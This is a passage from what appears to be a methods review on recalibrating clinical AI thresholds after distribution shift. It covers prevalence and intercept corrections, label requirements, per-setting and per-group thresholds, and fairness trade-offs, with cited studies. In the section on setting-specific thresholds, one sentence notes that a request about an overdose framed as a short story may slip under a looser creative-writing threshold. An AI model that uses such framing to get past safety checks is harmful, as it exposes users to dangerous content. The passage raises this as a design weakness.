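|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile cut-off | Flag the same share of patients as before | Unlabelled scores | A change that moves all scores in the same patients |
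| Prevalence correction | L′ = L + change in the log-odds of prevalence | Unlabelled scores, and the error rates at the original site | A pure prevalence shift |
| Intercept correction | L′ = L + a | A count of cases among scored patients | Risks that are too high or too low throughout |
| Temperature scaling | L′ = L / T | Labelled patients | Probabilities too far from 50%, or too close to it |
| Slope and intercept (Platt scaling) | L′ = a + b × L | More labelled patients | Wrong average risk and wrong spread together |
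| Refitted cut-off | New threshold, same scores | Enough labelled patients with and without the condition | Any change that leaves the ranking intact |

All six keep patients in the same order (as long as b is positive), so none can raise the AUROC, even when it has fallen because cases became harder.

### Repairs without labels

The flag rate, meaning the share of patients who score above the threshold, depends on the prevalence because it combines correct alerts with false ones. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) have stayed the same, a hospital can work backwards:

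prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the worked example, sensitivity is 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.236. A new hospital with a flag rate of 0.25 would estimate a prevalence of (0.25 − 0.236) / (0.90 − 0.236), or about 2%. It could then correct its probabilities with the odds formula.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a related method in 2002 that uses the model's probabilities. It corrects every probability for a first guess at the prevalence, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues extended the flag-rate method to any number of classes, using a table of how often the model confuses each class with the others.

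The 2% estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 patients, the flag rate can be off by up to 2.7 points in either direction by chance. The division increases this error to four points, so the true prevalence could be 6%. Scoring 10,000 patients cuts the error to 1.3 points. But the false-positive rate comes from 900 validation patients, and its uncertainty adds another four points, which scoring more unlabelled patients doesn't reduce.

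A wrong assumption does more harm. Suppose the prevalence is still 10% but the cases have become harder to detect and sensitivity has dropped to 0.61. The flag rate is then 0.273, and the formula gives a prevalence of 5.6%. A hospital using this figure would raise its threshold from 0.718 to about 1.03, reducing sensitivity further to 0.49. If every score had instead risen by 0.5, the formula would give a prevalence of 35%. The hospital would lower its threshold to about −0.07 and flag 72% of the patients without the condition, when it should have raised the threshold.

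A percentile cut-off corrects for the higher scores. The system flagged 30% of the validation cohort, so a hospital that keeps flagging its top 30% gets a threshold of 1.218, which restores both error rates. The same rule fails when the condition becomes rarer. At 2% prevalence, it would lower the threshold to about 0.55 and raise false alarms from 232 to 284 per 1,000 patients, even though fewer alerts are now justified.

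Clinics with limited staff may want a percentile threshold, which fixes the workload but leaves sensitivity dependent on how well the model ranks patients. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* (Namaganda, Gennatas and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 33,384 people at 11 clinics to predict whose treatment was failing to suppress the virus. A threshold set at the top 5% of risk scores flagged 325 of 6,677 test patients. A third of the flagged patients had an unsuppressed virus, but they were only 25.5% of all the test patients who did. A threshold meant to catch 95% of patients with an unsuppressed virus flagged everyone.

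Another option is to set the threshold so that the share of patients flagged matches the assumed prevalence of the condition. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* reports results for this method with classifiers trained on the Guangzhou collection of children's chest radiographs. On the official test images, a threshold tuned on validation images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.787. Matching the flag rate to an assumed prevalence reached 0.863, compared with 0.870 for the best possible threshold, which was chosen using the test labels.

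That success depended on a good estimate of the prevalence and on an unusual test set, in which 62.5% of the children had pneumonia. When the flag rate equals the prevalence, there are as many missed cases as false alarms. In the worked example, there are 39 of each per 1,000 patients, and the sensitivity is 0.61, far below the 0.90 the developers wanted. The researchers present the rule as a sensitivity analysis and do not recommend it for general use.

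The 2002 method has done worse on real shifts than in simulations. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested language models that judge whether an answer is correct and state a probability. They moved these judges between eight kinds of non-medical task, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. In simulations where only prevalence changed, the method lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, from 0.233 to 0.214. In real moves between tasks, recalibrating on the old task alone made the probabilities worse than the raw ones 34% of the time, and adding the prevalence correction raised this to 49%.

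Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee a repair from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose every patient at two hospitals gets the same score, but a quarter of patients have the condition at one hospital and three-quarters have it at the other. The unlabelled data are identical, so any method returns the same probability for both, and it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points at one of them. A hospital that repairs a threshold without labels therefore needs outside evidence of what changed, such as the date of a software update or a disease registry's count of cases.

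### Correcting the probabilities

With labels, a hospital can choose a, b or T to fit the corrected probabilities to local outcomes, usually by minimising the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened). If only the intercept is fitted, the best a makes the predicted number of cases equal the observed number. This correction needs the least outcome data, because the hospital needs only the total number of cases. The prevalence correction is a special case in which a comes from the change in prevalence, and equals −1.69 when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%.

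Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, applied an intercept correction to a model for Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children. The model uses seven routine findings to predict medium or giant aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the heart's arteries. Zhang and colleagues built it in Suzhou, where 2.4% of the children had such aneurysms, and tested it in Fuzhou, where 43 of 443 (9.7%) did.

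| In Fuzhou | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.089 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Zhang and colleagues resampled the training data until 49% of the children had aneurysms, which is a more likely cause of the error than the difference in incidence between the two cities, the cause they give. A model from a city with few cases should have underestimated risk in a city with many, but this one predicted almost five times too many cases. On new patients in Suzhou itself, the uncorrected model predicted about 18 times too many.

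If Fuzhou had adopted the version corrected in Suzhou, the effect of incidence would have appeared as an average prediction of about 3%, less than a third of the true rate. Zhang and colleagues started again from the uncorrected model, so a single value of a removed both errors.

Correcting one number left the slope near 0.7, so the differences between the children's predicted risks remained too large, and the model still overestimated risks above about 20%. Its corrected Brier score of 0.089 was no better than the 0.088 from giving every child a risk of 9.7%. The corrected model still had a higher net benefit than treating every child or none at thresholds between 7% and 22%, but that range is narrow, and the model's AUROC was 0.689.

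When a hospital corrects the model's probabilities, it also has to change the threshold. The model's public web calculator uses a threshold of 50.2%, apparently on the uncorrected scale. After the Fuzhou correction, a child at that threshold has a predicted risk of about 10%, so a hospital that kept the old threshold would flag almost nobody. Afrin and Shihab measured a similar failure. With the acceptance threshold fixed at 0.5, a slope-and-intercept correction fitted on other tasks reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728.

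Temperature scaling suits a model that is overconfident in both directions, because a temperature (T) above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. This makes it a poor choice for a rare condition when the model's average predicted risk is already roughly correct. A T of 2 would turn a predicted risk of 2% into 12.5%.

#### Labels from the wrong patients

For any of these corrections, the source of the labels matters more than their number. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* fitted a threshold and a temperature for each classifier on 770 images set aside from the training collection, with no patient in both groups. On the official test images, the new thresholds raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.090 over the default of 0.5, but missed a further possible gain of 0.083. The temperatures reduced the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169 and increased the error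 in 9 of 26 runs.

Unlike the validation images, the test images did not resemble the training images. A simple classifier could tell the training collection's normal radiographs from the test set's with an AUROC of 0.898. At the fitted thresholds, the pretrained models detected at least 96% of pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 56% to 67% of the normal images. Unlabelled scores from the right population, combined with a good guess at the prevalence, helped more than the 770 labels from the wrong population.

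A few labels from the right population can be enough to fit a simple correction. Afrin and Shihab compared corrections fitted on the old task with corrections fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new one. The table covers 448 moves between tasks by eight judges.

| Correction | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Moves made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope and intercept | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
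| Temperature | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All tasks except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Slope and intercept | New task, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | New task, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |

With 16 labels, fitting one number worked better than fitting two. The eight judges were small models whose probabilities were very poor and therefore easy to improve. For four somewhat larger models, a slope and intercept fitted on the old task made the probabilities worse in 55% of moves to a new task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the audit, the old task's correction raised the Brier score by 0.052, while a correction fitted on 16 new labels lowered it by 0.052. The Claude figures are less certain than the others because they average only 56 moves by a single judge, but the results suggest that reusing a correction from an old task is riskier when a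 model's probabilities are already good.

Medical models seem to need somewhat more labels. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested two models at three institutions and estimated how often their findings agreed with the reference labels. The error of these estimates fell as local labels were added in all six combinations of model and institution. In three of them, the error was below 0.03 by 200 labels for every method except one that gave every case the same estimate.

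### Moving the cut-off itself

A hospital that cares only about the alerts can keep the model's probabilities unchanged and choose a new cut-off using its own labelled patients. The vendor of the Scottish mammography system did this for each software version, and the same method made the list-and-check judge of AI-written notes usable again.

At its original threshold, the pneumonia classifier from Guangzhou caught 6.2% of pneumonia cases in Bangladesh. According to PYCAD, Nazim-E-Alam fitted a slope and intercept on 163 Bangladeshi radiographs, 5% of the collection, and sensitivity on the remaining images rose to 88.3%. But specificity fell from 99.9% to 47.9%, and the system flagged 78.5% of all images.

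The published false alarm count, 14.1 per 100 images, is lower than most clinics would see. The figures imply that about 73% of the children in the Bangladeshi collection had pneumonia, so there were few healthy children to flag by mistake. In a clinic where 10% have pneumonia, the same specificity would produce about 47 false alarms per 100 images. A sample of 163 from this collection contains only about 44 children without pneumonia, so it can estimate specificity only to within about 15 percentage points either way. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit on 200 different samples of that size, sensitivity recovered each time, but specificity varied widely.

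In other cases, a few dozen labels are enough to get almost all the benefit of a new cut-off. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five image networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They used one of three public collections at a time for training and tested on the other two. The average AUROC fell from 0.913 within the same collection to 0.702 on the others. They then refitted each threshold with Youden's index on some of the new images and tested it on the rest.

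| Share of new images used | None (old threshold) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Ten percent of a collection was only 48 to 70 images, and tripling that number barely improved balanced accuracy, because the refitted thresholds were already close to the best that the networks' ranking of patients allowed. If the scores of patients with and without glaucoma follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.702 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.646. On a fourth collection, where the networks ranked patients no better than chance, refitting changed balanced accuracy from 0.498 to 0.496.

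Refitting on 10% of the images raised specificity from 0.506 to 0.670 but lowered sensitivity from 0.726 to 0.609. This is a small gain by Youden's index, which gives equal weight to false positives and missed cases. A screening programme for a disease that causes permanent blindness might well prefer the old threshold, because it misses fewer cases.

### How many cases are enough

A hospital with more local cases can measure sensitivity more precisely. For a threshold that catches exactly 90% of the local cases, the table gives, for each number of cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity, the sensitivity to expect on later patients if the threshold was chosen on those same cases, and the number of patients the hospital would have to label to find that many cases.

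| Local cases | Caught | True sensitivity, 95% interval | Expected later, if chosen on these cases | Patients to label at 10% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% | 86% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 89% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 90% | 5,000 | 25,000 |

Twenty cases are enough to reveal a large drop in sensitivity. A threshold that catches only 10 of 20 almost certainly has a true sensitivity below 75%, and the frozen pneumonia threshold in Bangladesh would probably have caught one or two of 20. But 20 cases are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 75%. For most alerts, about 100 cases seem a reasonable minimum for choosing a threshold, and a hospital with fewer would do better to adjust only the intercept.

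Formally proving that a correction has failed takes many more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that can show, with 95% confidence, that a recalibrated judge is still miscalibrated on a new task. The test needs 1,266 labels per task to estimate each of the averages it uses to within 0.05. In simulations, it detected no failures with 256 labels and only 13% of them with 1,024. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence that the judge is calibrated, and they recommend using a small number of labels to fit a new correction instead.

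That advice is sound for small samples, but the test is weak partly because it relies on a bound that holds for any distribution of scores and checks six corrections at once. Counting the errors at a single threshold needs far fewer labels, as the table shows, and is usually enough for a hospital's purposes. The hospital should still set some labels aside for this count.

A hospital can also reduce the labelling work. In the worked example, the 697 patients below the threshold include only 10 with the condition, and most of those 10 score close to the threshold. Reviewers could check every patient just below the threshold and a random sample of those far below it, then give each sampled patient more weight to make up for the ones they skipped. This finds more missed cases per hour of work than a purely random sample.

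### Choosing another model, or training this one further

A hospital could instead look for a model from a population like its own. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six groups of patients in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration error increased with the difference in outcome rates between the group a model was developed on and the group it was applied to. The rank correlation was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Models from similar groups also led to better decisions.

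A hospital can look for a model developed on patients with a similar outcome rate, using only its own rate and the published ones. But correcting the intercept of its current model uses the same local rate and removes much of the same error, since a model fitted where 30% of patients relapse will predict too few relapses where 50% do. Switching models is worthwhile mainly if the new one also ranks local patients better, and similar outcome rates are weak evidence of that. Similar rates also don't guarantee a similar threshold, as the four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model found.

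Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on local cases, can also improve how the model ranks cases, but it needs the most data. In the Bangladeshi experiment, retraining the last part of the network on 326 labels gave no better AUROC than fitting a slope and intercept, which cannot change the ranking.

Fine-tuning on very few cases can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes adapting a model trained on hospital ultrasound images to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two local images made the model significantly worse. The error was 17.9 mm with four images, 16.9 mm with eight, 15.7 mm with sixteen and 16.0 mm with 27. The best result removed about a fifth of the 6.6 mm of error that was open to improvement, which implies that the error before fine-tuning was about 17 mm. On that estimate, it took about eight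 images to match the original model.

Changing the input can be more worthwhile than either. Rahman and colleagues adjusted the colours of every photograph to match the average of the training collection, which needs no labels from the new site. The average AUROC on unfamiliar collections rose from 0.702 to 0.755. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.69, more than any refitted threshold achieved. Training on two collections instead of one did not help (average AUROC 0.695).

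The AUROC on local patients is therefore a sensible guide to how the hospital should use its labels. If it is close to the original figure, a new threshold or intercept will recover most of the lost performance, and fine-tuning would take more resources to do the same. If it has dropped a lot, using more labels to refit the threshold soon stops helping.

### The case for recurring local validation

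Developers usually show that a model generalises by testing it once at one or two other hospitals. Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023 that this should be replaced by recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. The evidence on thresholds mostly supports them. Epic's sepsis model needed a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases, so a successful test at one would not have shown which threshold the other needed. Bertsimas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, because good calibration in an outside group may mean only that the group resembled the original one. Hospitals also have reason to repeat the test, since the Scottish mammography system's recall rates jumped when the mammography machines' software changed.

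The obvious objection to refitting is the time it takes. If a clinician needs ten minutes to review a record, reviewing 1,000 records takes about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, for one threshold in one system. A hospital with several AI systems would have to repeat the review for each of them, and again after each major change.

Small hospitals, and hospitals treating rare conditions, may have too few cases to refit a threshold even if they have the money. Fuzhou's 43 children with serious aneurysms were all the eligible cases in twelve years of records. At that rate the hospital would need about 28 years to collect 100, and by then its equipment, treatment and patients would all have changed. Labels can also be missing for reasons related to risk. In the Ugandan HIV programme, 38.6% of patients had no recorded viral load, and a threshold fitted on the other patients may not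 suit them.

These objections count against requiring every hospital to run a full validation, but they are weaker against local checks in general. A small hospital can count its cases and correct the intercept, and it can monitor its flag rate without labelling any patients. If a shift comes from a product, hospitals can share the labels. One threshold per version of the mammography software, or one set of checked notes per AI scribe, could serve every clinic that uses the same product, as long as their patients are similar. If a shift comes from the patients, a small hospital can pool its cases with those of hospitals that treat similar patients, though a threshold that suits the group may be wrong for that hospital.

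## Thresholds that vary with the case or the patient group

A refitted threshold is still one number for every patient in the hospital. If cases differ in difficulty, or if scores run higher in one patient group than in another, that number will be too loose for some patients and too strict for others. Developers have tried varying the threshold by case difficulty, by the setting where people use the system, and by the patient's race, sex or age.

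### Sampling until the model's answer is clear

A language model's answer to a hard case may change from one call to the next, so a system can call the model more times on such cases and pass on those that stay unclear. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a system of this kind that screens text for self-harm risk. It has three agents in a chain, a front-line counsellor, a supervisor and a compliance officer, each played by a language model with its own instructions. Each agent labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate".

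1. All three labels start as candidates.
2. In each round, the system calls the model once for every remaining candidate and updates the share of that candidate's calls that returned it.
3. It puts an interval of ± √[ln(12n² / δ) / (2n)] around each share, where n is the number of calls for that label and δ is the accepted chance of an error.
4. It drops a label when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of the leader's.
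5. If one label remains, the agent returns it. If the call budget runs out first, the agent returns "escalate".

An escalated text goes to the next agent, and a clinician reads it if all three agents escalate it. The paper's sample-size figures imply a δ of 0.05. At that level, the intervals separate only after 24 calls per label, or 72 in total, even if the model gives the same answer every time. Every text therefore went to a clinician when the budget was 10 or 50 calls per agent. With a budget of 100, the most frequent label has to lead the next by more than about 80 percentage points. The method still uses a fixed threshold, but applies it to how consistently the model answers.

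Karnam and Joshi tested the system on 161 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, and on 250 Reddit posts, 50 of them from a forum for people considering suicide.

| | One call, one agent | One call per agent | Up to 100 calls per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies: safe ones flagged | 0.159 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Chatbot replies: unsafe ones missed | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.283 |
| Chatbot replies: sent to a clinician | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
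| Reddit: safe posts flagged | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.227 |
| Reddit: suicide-forum posts missed | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The false-positive rate fell by 40%, from 0.159 to 0.095, but judging from the published intervals, this was a change from 7 of 44 replies to 4 of 42. The adaptive system labelled one more safe reply correctly and sent two more to a clinician. It averaged 86 to 89 calls per reply, and a single call to each agent had already removed two of the seven false positives.

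Missed cases did not improve because, when a model consistently makes the same mistake, extra calls only make the system more confident in it. The method's guarantee has the same limit, since it ensures only that, with 95% probability, an agent never drops the label the model would give most often. Karnam and Joshi describe this as never committing confidently to a wrong label, but "wrong" here means different from the model's usual answer, not from the truth. They also prove that errors, defined the same way, grow only logarithmically with the number of patients, but a model that consistently misses 10% of people at risk will still miss twice as many when the number of patients doubles.

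They attribute the missed cases to poor labels, which is plausible for some. Several chatbot replies labelled unsafe were appropriate refusals. Of the five Reddit posts that every version missed, two denied any suicidal intent and one came from a carer asking how to help. The other two expressed distress indirectly, and a clinician might have wanted to see them.

A system can also keep a separate confidence threshold for each level of difficulty. Salem and colleagues tested separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions after making hard questions more common. Unlike the single threshold, these never exceeded the 10% error limit in 500 random splits. When a different model's score defined difficulty, they exceeded it in 2% of splits. The separate thresholds were stricter than necessary, with an average error of 3.4%. A version that guarantees the limit for every group answered only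 48% of questions on the original mix, compared with 85% for the single threshold. Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise a hard case before answering it, and they cannot help where confidence is unrelated to correctness.

### A threshold for each setting

The harm rule gives a reason to vary thresholds by setting, since a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than a badly written short story. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a layer that decides whether a chatbot should answer. It scores each request for safety, confidence, limits of knowledge, suitability to the context, and repetition. The base safety threshold of 0.8 rises to 0.95 for medical requests and falls to 0.70 for creative writing. It is then lowered according to the level of trust assigned to the user.

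Sharma and colleagues compared these thresholds with a fixed threshold of 0.6 for every score. Refusals of harmless medical requests fell from 15% to 2%, and refusals of harmless creative requests fell from 25% to 3%. Across all settings, the layer caught 98% of unsafe requests, up from 80%.

The published rule cannot explain the improvement in the medical result. It refuses a request if any of the first four scores falls below its threshold, and all four medical thresholds are above 0.6 before the adjustment for trust. Raising the thresholds from 0.6 to these values would not remove any refusals. The improvement may come from the repetition score, which leads to refusal when it is too high and had a looser cut-off in the adaptive version. If the code instead refuses requests with high scores, the medical thresholds are the most lenient of all, which is the opposite of what was intended.

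The requests came from public benchmarks and from prompts written for the test, with simulated levels of user trust. Such requests can show whether the layer's decisions match the labels of two reviewers and how quickly it responds (43 milliseconds on average), but not how often it would turn away real patients, who word their questions differently and ask mostly harmless ones. The test also does not support the value of 0.95, because the researchers set the adjustments in advance instead of fitting them to outcomes. In its strictest mode, the layer caught every unsafe request and half of its refusals were correct, as would happen if it refused everything and half the requests were unsafe.

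Thresholds that vary by setting also give people a way around the stricter ones. If someone asks about an overdose in the form of a short story, the system may apply its threshold for creative writing.

### Deferral after a second check

A system can keep its threshold fixed and require each case to pass other checks as well. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as hip or spinal problems. The system accepts a category only if the model's confidence is at least 0.60, the note contains symptoms that a physician-reviewed list links to that category, and the text passes a check for language problems such as mixed scripts. Otherwise it defers the note to a clinician.

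The researchers tested the model on a balanced set, with equal numbers of notes in each category, and on a set with the hospital's natural prevalence. In the natural-prevalence set, hip problems made up 54% of the English and Hindi notes but 5% of the Punjabi ones, and spinal problems made up 56% of the Punjabi notes but under 3% of the others. Average accuracy was 81.7% on the balanced set and 87.9% at natural prevalence. From the balanced set to natural prevalence, calibration error fell from 0.159 to 0.049 for English and rose from 0.082 to 0.104 for Punjabi, so the same confidence threshold did not correspond to the same accuracy in every language.

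Ali and colleagues tested deferral only at natural prevalence, on 5,000 notes.

| | English | Hindi | Punjabi | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the system accepts everything | 73.2% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Deferred to a clinician | 25.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Correct among accepted notes | 85.4% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% |

About 62% of the deferred notes had a wrong category, compared with 16% of the accepted ones, so the checks did pick out notes that were more likely to be wrong. However, before deferral the same model was wrong on about 28% of these 5,000 notes, compared with 12.1% of the full test set. The 5,000 notes were a random sample of that set, and chance would move the error rate of such a sample by only about one point. The paper calls the sample a stress test but does not explain the difference, so a hospital cannot know which error rate to expect before deferral.

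The figures also do not show which check helped most. The language check alone deferred 30% of notes, more than the complete system that includes it, so the partial versions must have used different settings.

### One threshold, unequal errors

Punjabi notes had both the most deferrals and the most errors among accepted notes. Such differences between patient groups can arise because the model ranks one group's cases less accurately, or because one group's scores are higher overall. A group whose scores are all 0.5 higher, as in the last row of the earlier worked example, has the same AUROC as everyone else but more false alarms.

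Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which explanation applies to 117 chest X-ray models. They set each model's threshold to catch 80% of positive validation images, applied it to all patients, and compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients within two hospitals.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
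| Models with a significant race gap in false positives | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positives, per 100 healthy images | 12 | 6 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

The false-positive gap persisted in 88 models when the researchers also limited the comparison to patients of similar age whose images showed the same view. The threshold is therefore the first place to look for the cause of a group difference in these models. The evidence that the models rank patients equally well in each group is weaker. In Boston, the median gap in AUROC was 0.060, and the test could usually detect only gaps above 0.082. The 117 models also share patients, so their results are not independent.

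Pooling data from the hospitals would have been misleading. In the pooled data, one model gave false positives for a collapsed lung on 34% of Asian patients' images and 11% of Hispanic patients' images. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of that gap may come from differences between the hospitals.

### Equal risk or equal error rates

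Separate thresholds can remove such gaps, but people disagree about what to equalise. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) lists two common criteria. Calibration within groups means that a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a 10% rate of disease in every group. Equalised odds means that sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in every group.

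The conflict arises in a worked example where a condition affects 10% of group A and 2% of group B. The score distribution for sick people is the same in both groups, as is the score distribution for healthy people.

| | Group A | Group B, same risk cut-off | Group B, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 0.718 | 1.565 | 0.718 |
| Risk at the threshold | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
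| Specificity | 0.764 | 0.94 | 0.764 |
| False alarms per correct alert | 2.4 | 4.3 | 12.9 |

The odds formula implies that a score with the same likelihood ratio in two groups with different starting odds cannot be calibrated for both, unless it separates sick from healthy patients perfectly.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) corrects a common overstatement of this result. A calibrated score cannot have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same outcome, but it can rank patients equally well in both groups. It can also have equal error rates at one operating point if the hospital sets the risk threshold at 1.1% for one group and 5.9% for the other, as in the last column.

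Using different thresholds for two patient groups is hard to justify if errors do the same harm in both, because a risk cut-off based on those harms is then the same for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that equal false-positive rates require different thresholds even when the groups have the same interests at stake, but that different thresholds are fair when those interests differ. For example, an operation that is more dangerous for older patients justifies a higher cut-off for them.

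People in group B who have the condition can still rightly object that the system misses a third of them but only a tenth of those in group A. A lower threshold for group B would catch more of them, but it would also cause more false alarms among people in the group who don't have the condition. A better test would catch more of them without adding false alarms.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, that methods for equalising error rates may give each band of scores its own chance of a positive decision, so two similar patients in one group can have very different chances. They replace the jumps between bands with a probability that changes gradually with the score. This is fairer to patients near a boundary, but it still leaves part of a medical decision to chance.

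A more defensible way to use group membership is to correct each group's scores so that a stated risk of 10% means 10% in every group, and then apply one risk cut-off. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) explains that if calibration differs between groups, one threshold on the scores amounts to different thresholds on true risk. Correcting the scores has the same effect as setting a separate threshold on each group's original scores, while still treating patients at equal risk the same way. It depends on accurate labels, though. If doctors underdiagnose a condition in one group, the corrected scores will understate that group's risk.

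#### Using race and sex in practice

All of these corrections require the hospital to record the attribute reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues assigned each Boston patient the race recorded most often across their admissions, and excluded people with other or missing values from the comparison. A patient whose recorded race changes between visits could get a different threshold each time.

Mentioning race or sex in a language model's prompt can change the score. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* describes adding race or sex labels to otherwise identical prompts about 705 dental X-rays. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all changed some recommendations. The shifts were small, all under 6% of one step on the rating scale, but Claude gave Black patients a worse prognosis and Asian patients a better one than White patients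 with the same image. A hospital that uses group thresholds should therefore keep the patient's group out of the prompt and use it only to choose the threshold.

### The cost of small groups

Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves fewer labelled patients to fit each one. In the worked example, a threshold meant to catch 90% of cases is typically off by about 0.38 if the hospital fits it on 20 cases, and by about 0.17 with 100 cases. The error with 20 cases is about three quarters of the 0.5 shift that the threshold is supposed to correct, so a small group may do no better than with the shared threshold.

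When a condition is rare, matching the false-positive rate takes fewer patients than matching the sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, a group with 20 cases also has 180 people without the condition, which is enough to estimate, to within about 0.10, the threshold that gives a specificity of 0.764. This method works only if scores have shifted by the same amount in people with and without the condition.

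Guaranteeing an error limit takes still more cases. To certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 answered cases without an error. If a hospital wants the limit to hold for five groups at once and splits the 5% risk of failure equally among them, each group needs 44. Salem and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases and let small groups fall back on the threshold of a larger group that contains them. That is a reasonable compromise, but the fallback is least reliable for a small group that differs from the rest of the larger group.

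Small samples can also hide a gap that matters. *P-WIN deployment* reports on a model (not a language model) that warns of deterioration in a children's intensive-care unit. It caught 83% of events in White patients and 57% in Black patients. The paper describes the model as fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), but the interval for Black patients, 33% to 81%, implies only about 16 events. With a gap of 26 points, that result is a reason to collect more data rather than evidence of equal performance. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests an auditing method on synthetic data, makes the general point that a result can be non-significant either because there is no disparity or because the smallest group is too small to reveal one.

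### Error rates by group for language models

In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) fitted separate thresholds to a language model's scores. They trained models to find stigmatising language, such as wording that doubts or blames the patient, in 754 hospital notes. About half of the notes concerned gender-expansive patients, including transgender and nonbinary people. For these patients, using the wrong pronouns also counted as stigmatising. The table shows results on held-out notes for the best-known type of model they tested, a transformer adapted to this task.

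| | Thresholds chosen for accuracy | Thresholds chosen for equal false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false-positive rate | 15.76 points | 6.65 points |

Accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 83.4%, a difference of one note in a test set of about 151. The narrower gap also rests on few notes. Only about 28 of the test notes concerned gender-expansive patients and contained no stigmatising language, so one more false positive would raise that group's false positive rate by 3.6 points. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same notes they had used for training, where a model's scores are usually more extreme than on new notes.

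Equal error rates would not make the flags equally reliable, because stigmatising language appeared in 62% of notes about gender-expansive patients and 26% of other notes. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 15% in both groups, about 90% of flags would be correct in the first group and 65% in the second. Xue and colleagues intend the model for auditing notes, and they prioritised false positives so that it would not unfairly single out one group's notes. Missed cases might matter more for a system that decides who gets treatment.

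Their method also requires the system to identify which patients are gender-expansive before it chooses a threshold. The hospital's gender field often records sex assigned at birth, so the researchers searched the notes for relevant words and checked the results by hand. A hospital would have to automate that step, and any patient misclassified would get the wrong threshold.

Other studies measured gaps between groups without trying to correct them. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared models that predict disease from earlier notes. On records from Boston, a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model was 19 points more sensitive for women than for men, while another system based on a language model was 10 points more sensitive for men. Because the direction of the gap depends on the model, a hospital cannot reuse group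 thresholds when it changes models.

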